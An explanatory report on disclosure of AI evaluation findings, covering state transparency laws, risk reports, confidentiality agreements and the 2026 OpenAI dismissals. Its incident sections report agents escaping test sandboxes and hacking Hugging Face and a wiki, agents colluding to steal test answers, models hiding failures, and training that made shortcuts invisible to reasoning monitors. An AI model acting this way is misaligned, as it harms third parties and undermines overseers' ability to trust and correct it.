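# Who may disclose model outputs and internal evaluations to the public

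## What the public does not see, and who does

Companies that train AI models learn a great deal about them that outsiders cannot observe. Engineers test a model for months before its release, use it inside the company and log what it does. Customers get the finished product and a document that summarises some of the tests. Whether the rest may be disclosed, and by whom, depends on a mix of contracts, statutes and custom. The question matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them), because some of their test findings bear on the safety of people who never use their products.

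### Outputs, transcripts, tests and reports

A model output is anything a model produces in response to an input, such as a paragraph, a piece of code or a command to another program. A transcript is the record of a whole session, which for a chatbot is a conversation. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself using software tools. Its transcript contains the instructions, every command and its result, and often the chain of thought, which is the text the model writes to reason before it acts. Developers often hide the chain of thought from customers.

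An internal evaluation is a test that a company runs on its own model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. The results are not public by default. Some evaluations are scored exams. Others put the model in a staged situation to see what it does, such as a hacking exercise in which it must break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret string.

The public learns some of this from two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a model and summarises its tests and safeguards; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many people still use the older name, "model card". A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are, often with a fuller private version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a risk report every three to six months rather than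 at each release. The report must also cover some models that only the company's staff use, and an unreleased model would ordinarily get no system card. In the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model that it has no plans to release.

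The developer chooses what goes into both documents. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Published test scores have the same weakness. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-test pairs. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of those settings and the developers none.

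A series of accidents in 2026 gives an idea of how much the public summaries leave out. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model, Claude, had reached the real internet from a supposedly sealed exercise and broken into other people's systems. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Staff found the transcripts while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It released one of the incident transcripts to the public.

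In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer reading, and experiments that restarted the model partway through with altered evidence, the company instead saw biased reasoning and recklessness, in a more serious form than its system cards had described. The original records had not changed. A reader who had only the July summary could not have caught the mistake, which is a strong argument for letting somebody outside the company read transcripts as well as conclusions.

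### Why it stays private

The simplest reason is that the company holds the records. The model runs on computers the company owns or rents, the logs are stored there, and a business generally does not have to show its records to outsiders. Some laws now make exceptions for frontier developers.

Contracts also restrict disclosure. Staff, contractors and hired evaluators typically sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to share non-public information. The company may itself have promised confidentiality to customers and partners, so it may not be free to publish everything it holds.

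Companies also have trade secrets, which are valuable because rivals lack them. United States law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so careless sharing can forfeit the protection. Anthropic's policy allows for this risk. Outside reviewers of a risk report are supposed to receive almost everything, but the company may withhold an item if sharing it would "endanger our legal right to treat it as confidential". Anthropic expects this to be uncommon.

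For the public version the same policy lists four grounds for redaction, that is, for removing material before publication:

- legal obligations, such as export controls, national-security restrictions and contracts with third parties
- intellectual property, including training methods and other business secrets
- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

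Only the third is directly about dangerous knowledge, though national-security restrictions can overlap with it. The others can apply to facts that would harm only the company or the person concerned. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and says it will try to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general.

Avoiding embarrassment is surely also a motive for withholding information, though it is not on the list. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that a company may attract scrutiny from the public or regulators if it admits its models work with little human supervision. They think developers can handle most objections to disclosure by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to trusted parties, but they concede that summaries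 reduce the risk of scrutiny without removing it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated, and least of all about systems that developers use only in-house. It also acknowledges that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets.

### Who holds the information

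Access varies even within one company. Anthropic commits to giving the complete risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, also receive the report. Former employees still have what they remember, and they usually remain bound by their confidentiality agreements.

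Hired evaluators come next. METR (2026) sorts the company data it handles into four levels:

1. material already public, such as published transcripts
2. unpublished results from public models
3. results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include hidden chains of thought
4. the most sensitive business information, such as model architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents

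How much access an evaluator gets depends on the engagement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal risk report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. But for the investigation of the four hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to give access to transcripts from well beyond the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information with METR. Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents that the companies use internally.

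Government institutes hold some of the same material. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of their classifiers, which are filters that detect forbidden requests. The government testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards for all kinds of forbidden requests), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

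Outside researchers without a contract can study only released models and the traces those models leave. That can be enough to uncover a problem. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. Ordinary users have their own conversations and will sometimes be the first to notice odd behaviour, but they see only released models with the safeguards switched on.

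Organisations affected by a model's actions also see some of what the public does not. Nolan reports that OpenAI alerted more than 100 of them to "misaligned agent activity". A victim has its own server logs and may never have signed an agreement with the developer.

### Who might be told, and how much

The possible recipients of a disclosure are a manager or the board, regulators and other public authorities, other safety organisations, the press, and the general public. The same fact can be proper to report to one of these and a firing offence to share with another. Shortly before October 5, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Charlie Bullock, a legal-policy specialist quoted by Nolan, said that California protects whistleblowers from dismissal if they go to the government or raise the matter internally,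 but that he knew of no law covering disclosure to a private safety group.

Companies also voluntarily promise different information to different recipients. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on what they had committed to share about their evaluation results. Anthropic got 77% for naming the public, government, staff, the board and its trust as recipients. OpenAI got 64% for promising to publish factors relevant to its decisions on major deployments and to let employees request summaries of test results. Google DeepMind got 43%. It said it aimed to inform government authorities of certain severe risks, but it promised the public no evaluation results. The scores do not measure whether companies kept these promises, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

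Whether something may be disclosed depends on who is speaking, to whom, and in how much detail. The level of detail can be a problem even when the speaker is willing and the recipient is a legislator. After Anthropic disclosed its first three hacking incidents, US congressman Greg Casar asked for more. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions it believed the company had not fully answered, including what task prompts the models had received and what their reasoning traces showed. Casar already knew the number of incidents but wanted the material he needed to judge them.

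To illustrate the three questions, suppose a frontier developer tests an unreleased model on 100 runs of a difficult task. In 3 of them, the model fails and hides the failure from the people or programs that grade its work. The company's file on the test has four parts.

| Part of the invented file | What an outsider could judge from it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The rate, 3 in 100 | That the behaviour occurs, and very roughly how often | That a new model exists |
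| The transcripts | Whether the model concealed its failure or merely misreported it | Hidden reasoning, internal tools, possibly hazardous content |
| The test prompts | Whether the test was fair, and whether other models do the same | The test itself, which later models might learn to recognise |
| Details of the training method | What may have caused the behaviour | Commercial secrets |

The rate is the easiest part for a company to publish, but alone it is weak evidence. If the 100 runs are a fair sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%. Readers also can't tell from the rate whether the hidden failures were trivial. On METR's scale, the rate and the transcripts would both be at the third level, because they come from a private model, and the training method would be at the fourth.

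Whether a disclosure is allowed depends on who makes it and who receives it. The company may publish the rate in a system card at any time. An engineer who takes the whole file to the board is in a very different position from one who sends it to a newspaper. A hired evaluator who saw the same three runs would have to check its contract. A user who notices the same behaviour after release can describe it to anyone, but has no access to the file.

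Without disclosure, neither the public nor its legislators can judge a risk that the public may have to bear, but careless disclosure may help an attacker get past a safeguard or a rival build a more capable model sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Sharing information in confidence eases the trade-off, but each additional holder is another target for theft. In May 2026, for example, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's systems, apparently without getting any sensitive data.

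Both dangers appeared together in November 2026, over the question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public risk report had put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),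 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but readers outside the company cannot check it.

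## What companies must publish and what they may keep back

A frontier developer may publish a finding because a statute requires it to, because it has promised to, or because it wants to. The difference matters most when the finding reflects badly on the developer. A government can penalise a company for breaking a legal duty, whereas breaking a promise usually damages only the company's reputation. If the company was free to leave a finding out, outsiders are unlikely to notice that it is missing.

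California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. A company that promises in its framework to publish a risk assessment with each new model is therefore legally required to do so.

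In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including ones for "loss of control" dangers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported this as a possible breach of SB 53. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A company can lower its legal risk by promising less, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

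### What three states require

New York and Illinois have followed California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds the same core template in all three laws. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin in January 2028.

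The laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have heavier duties. For a company just over that revenue threshold, California's maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

A large developer's framework has to describe, among other things, how it:

- decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous
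- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft
- responds to incidents
- handles the risks of using models inside the company

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. None of the three laws sets a level of safety that the framework must reach. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, pointed out that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

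Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, no later than its release. Most of the required contents are basic facts, such as supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough. "Catastrophic" covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped control. So a developer might well find that its model habitually hides small failures and conclude that the finding does not belong in the summary.

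The laws treat incidents separately. All three define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

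California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The deadlines also run from different points. Suppose a company has good reason on March 3 to believe that a model out of its control has injured someone, and confirms this on March 10. New York and Illinois require the report by March 6, because their 72 hours start when the company knows enough for a reasonable belief. California's 15 days start when the company "discovers" the incident, a word that SB 53 does not define. If discovery means confirmation, the company has until March 25. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

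| Document | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency reports | Everyone, through the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident report | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: the emergency management agency and the attorney general | No. Lawmakers and the governor get an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois |
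| Summary of risks from internal use | The same California and New York offices; in Illinois, the emergency management agency | No |
| Annual audit report (Illinois only) | The emergency management agency and the attorney general, in redacted form | Yes, with redactions |

The confidential documents are also exempt from state public-records laws, so a journalist cannot get them by filing a request. California's legislature explained that such reports may contain information that would endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, but they need not tell the public that a particular incident happened.

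Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law gives readers no procedure for contesting a redaction.

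Illinois goes furthest. Its law is the first in the US to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Once a year, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer has complied with its own framework and the publication rules. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit mainly tests compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework could presumably pass.

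California also considered requiring independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments removed that requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

The federal government requires less of companies. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that legislators from both parties have drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require the makers of leading models to disclose risks. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out.

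### The European code

In the European Union, the main reader of a safety framework is the regulator. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the general-purpose AI code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that signatories must give the EU AI Office, the supervising body, a framework that meets specified criteria.

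The code expects companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove commercially sensitive material or details that would weaken a safeguard. European officials may therefore hold a more detailed account of a model's risks than anything California makes public, but ordinary Europeans have a weaker claim to see it.

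### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies transparency scores out of 100. Its indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release, and each comes with a description of adequate disclosure. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could respond to their scores.

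Companies averaged about 41 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

The drop from 2024 is hard to interpret because the team changed many of the indicators and added new companies, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also partly measures effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

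The index's section on evaluations is more relevant to worrying behaviour than much of the rest, which covers matters such as data sources and energy. Companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. Reuel and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for missing settings. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which makes a high score hard to interpret because the model may have seen the answers.

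*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. The benchmark is demanding for a young field, as the study acknowledges. More troubling, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, so outsiders, including the attorney general under SB 53, would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its word.

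There are signs of further retreat since then. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly grades AI companies, found that many of the companies building frontier models were quietly walking back safety commitments. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, cited this recent warning in its coverage of the Hugging Face breach.

### Google's training accident

Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings that no statute clearly requires them to disclose. In October 2026 Google released *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which described a training accident. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but by mistake the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

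If Google had published only the first number, readers would probably have concluded that the penalty worked. The second number shows that much of the behaviour had only become harder to see, which matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct. Other developers could learn from the mistake, and the two percentages seem unlikely to help an attacker.

SB 53 did not clearly require Google to report this, because the accident injured nobody and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments could have left it out. The result was also useful to Google, which cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The disclosure deserves credit, but it is weak evidence of what Google would do with a finding that counted against its policies.

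### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI's record is less even. It disclosed its 2026 incidents at very different speeds.

- **July:** Hugging Face detects an intrusion and shuts it down. According to KQED, OpenAI connects the attack to its own testing only days later. It then announces what happened.
- **August 10:** A California emergency-services official tells a legislative hearing that the breach did not have to be reported under SB 53.
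- **August 24:** News emerges that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out.
- **By September 7:** Independent researchers reveal that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI had reportedly known for months.
- **Around October 1:** OpenAI says that it has alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". One incident involved an attempt on the Australian government, the second such case. In the same week California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, serves the company with a subpoena.
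- **November 16:** California sues OpenAI.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Yet Jonathan Snow, the official at the August hearing, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators made the details public instead.

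LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that three of the four categories of incident did not apply, because the breach had not caused deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category covers deceptive models, and LawAI thought it far from clear that the breach met all of its conditions. One condition is that the behaviour took place outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue about that, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to break into another company. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill, which he vetoed in 2024.

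In announcing the breach, OpenAI called for stronger alignment, better cyber protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests. Nolan reports that the company, which was slow to disclose other incidents, has conceded it needs clearer disclosure standards. The admission is fair, but it does not explain why the wiki incident stayed private for months.

OpenAI may have moved faster on the Hugging Face incident because Hugging Face had caught the intruder itself and could have gone public at any time. But two incidents can't establish a pattern, and one investigation may have been harder than the other. The October notice gave the affected organisations a chance to check their systems, while the public learned mainly that there were more than 100 of them.

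A company that is free to decide what to publish can still be sued over what it has already said. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and that its poor security made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A cautious company might respond to such rules by checking its claims more carefully or by publishing fewer of them.

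### Models used only inside the company

The state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Letting an outside evaluator test the model does not count. So a developer can use a powerful new model for months to write code and run experiments without publishing anything about that model. If it never releases the model, it never has to publish a transparency report on it.

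California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months by default. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the supervising office must agree to the change. Officials may share the summaries only with staff who need to know.

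An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments for internal models public. The Assembly committee lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The public still gets the framework's general account of how a company manages internal use. That account can show that the company has a procedure for models that evade oversight, but it doesn't report specific incidents.

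This gap is serious because some of the most revealing behaviour happens before release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came out of a company's own testing. SB 53 did not by itself oblige Anthropic to tell the public in August about the internal model it has no plans to release. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to trusted parties, which would restore part of what the California amendments removed.

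### Who should choose the moment

Companies have decent reasons for wanting to control when they disclose incidents. Investigations take time, and a company that speaks on the second day may get the cause wrong. Anthropic had to revise its July account of its own hacking incidents. Publishing an agent's escape route before anyone has closed it could help others use it, and a victim may need time to secure its systems. Short deadlines might also leave regulators with many reports of events that companies don't yet fully understand.

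These are good reasons to withhold details from the public for a time, but much weaker reasons not to tell a regulator or a victim, who can be warned in confidence. The state laws already allow for early uncertainty, since an incident report needs only a short, plain description and the company may amend it later. Anthropic's revision also shows one advantage of publishing early. Because the July version was public, readers could see that the company had changed its mind about something important.

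A company can also benefit from delaying disclosure for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as an approaching product launch or a lawsuit. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company is delaying for these reasons or to investigate carefully, so leaving the decision entirely to the company is unsatisfactory even when it is acting in good faith. Casar, the congressman who pressed Anthropic for details of its incidents, has called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

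A sensible rule would require companies to warn regulators and victims quickly and confidentially, then publish an account by a fixed date. The state laws require the warning to regulators, but only for a narrow class of incidents, and they set no date for a public account. New York could add one without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets the supervising office consider further publication requirements and specifically mentions information about what follows a critical safety incident.

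## Confidentiality agreements

The state laws set out what a company must publish. A confidentiality agreement, which staff typically sign when they join, mainly determines what they may say about everything else. This contract, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids them to share non-public information they learn through the job. It may be a separate document or a few clauses of an employment contract.

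### What the contract forbids

Confidentiality agreements usually define confidential information broadly. The definition covers any non-public fact about the company's products, research, finances or plans, even if nobody has marked it secret, and anything customers and partners have shared in confidence. An internal evaluation that the company hasn't published is therefore confidential, however alarming its results.

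Courts set some limits on confidentiality agreements. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former employee of a trading firm from working in his field. The ruling protects people who want to change jobs, but it offers little protection to someone who wants to publicise a test result.

Two companies that exchange secrets often agree on a term of a few years. An employee's duty usually has no end date and continues after the job does, so a researcher who resigns in protest is no freer to describe last month's tests than before. Most agreements make exceptions for information that is:

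- **Already public**, provided the speaker was not the one who leaked it.
- **Independently learned**, either before joining or from somebody who was free to share it. This rarely helps an employee whose only source was the company's own server.
- **Compelled by law**, for instance by a subpoena or court order. The employee must usually warn the company first, where the law allows, and hand over no more than the order demands.

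Statutes also override the contract for certain reports, mostly those to government, under the rules on whistleblower protection.

After a breach, the company can dismiss the employee, sue for damages, or ask a court for an injunction against further disclosure. To win damages, it has to prove both the breach and a loss. An injunction works best before publication, because it can't make published information secret again. Dismissal needs the least proof, since employment in California is "at will" by default and an employer can end it without showing misconduct, as long as its reason is legal. A developer would find it hard to quantify the harm from one leaked safety finding, so an employee probably has more to fear from losing the job than from a lawsuit.

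### An engineer with three hidden failures

In the invented test from earlier, an unreleased model failed and hid the failure in 3 of 100 runs. An engineer who has signed a standard confidentiality agreement has the whole file, and the company has published nothing.

| Recipient | What the agreement alone lets her share |
|---|---|
| Her manager, or colleagues working on the model | The whole file, as ordinary work |
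| The board or an internal safety committee | Normally the whole file, though company policy may prescribe a route |
| A hired evaluator | Whatever the company has approved for that evaluator, if dealing with it is part of her job |
| A friend at another safety organisation | Nothing from the file, not even the rate |
| A journalist | Nothing until the company publishes, and then only what it published |
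| A court or agency with a subpoena | What the subpoena demands |

She may still discuss public research on models that hide their failures and say that she finds it worrying. If the company later publishes the rate in a system card, she may repeat it, but the transcripts stay confidential.

The case is harder if a user notices the same behaviour after release and posts it online. The engineer may discuss the post, but if she adds "we saw that in testing", she also discloses that the company already knew about the behaviour. That knowledge may matter more to the public than the behaviour itself, but her contract stops her from confirming it.

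### Trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who signed it, but trade secret law can also apply to others. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out.

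A person breaks the law by acquiring such a secret through theft, bribery, or other improper means. It is also illegal to use or disclose the secret without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone with a duty to protect it.

Suppose the engineer gives the design of the unreleased model to her friend at the other safety organisation, who posts it online. The developer has no contract with the friend, but it can still sue if the friend had reason to know that the engineer was breaking a promise. A court could order the friend to take the design down and pay for the developer's losses, with extra damages of up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious conduct. Stealing a trade secret for somebody's economic benefit can also be a federal crime. A rival that arrives at the same design through its own research has not broken trade secret law.

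Trade secret law covers fewer facts than the contract does. The training method in the engineer's file would very likely qualify as a trade secret. It is doubtful that the rate of 3 in 100 would, because secrecy about it mostly protects the company's reputation. Knowledge of what fails can be a trade secret, and the developer could argue that a rival would save money by knowing which training methods produce dishonest models. But a rival would learn very little from the rate alone. An outsider who receives only the rate is therefore in a much safer position than the engineer who passed it on.

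### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the breach, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

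OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9, it publicly accused them of a breach of trust and violating "clear policies", and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

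OpenAI has said much less about the details. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports, notes that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three researchers had violated.

These statements refer to company policies, which can forbid things that a confidentiality agreement does not. An employee might break a policy by using an unapproved messaging app or opening a colleague's email, without disclosing anything to outsiders. So OpenAI could be right that all three broke its rules even if one or more of them never leaked a secret.

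The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They deny being the source for an article in The Information about a supposed new design that makes OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor, and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never put the accusation to them.

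The three accounts of the dismissal differ. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says he made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time, during an unprecedented investigation.

Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to preserve monitorability, meaning the ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, he also coordinated with board members and executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details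 from documents before sharing them.

In Wang's account, which involves no outsider, OpenAI told her that it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Only news reports describe what the three allegedly shared, and they differ. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) instead describes suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert. The layout of a computer system might help an evaluator understand how agents escaped from it, while the design of a new model is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

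The expert was reportedly Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face breach alongside METR. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

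The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use the setting for ordinary privacy and its use doesn't show what the messages contained. But the best evidence may now be gone, which also hurts the researchers if they are telling the truth. A company could reasonably forbid the setting in work conversations for this reason, though it is not publicly known whether OpenAI had a written rule about it.

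Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Greenblatt received any confidential information, whether it concerned the investigation, or whether anyone at OpenAI had approved the conversations. They also do not know whether OpenAI accuses all three of the same thing.

The suspicion that OpenAI was punishing outspoken staff is also hard to test. Bot Mutiny cites a CNBC report that all three had posted on X in September, either raising safety concerns or calling on companies to "pace" frontier development, or slow it so that safety work can catch up. But according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing, so supporting it didn't set the three apart. Their work with outside organisations was more unusual, and Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to that work.

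### Who authorises a conversation

Most employees can simply avoid discussing unpublished work with outsiders. Korbak could not, because his job required such discussions. OpenAI must have authorised him to disclose something when it assigned him to METR's investigation, but the assignment alone does not establish how much.

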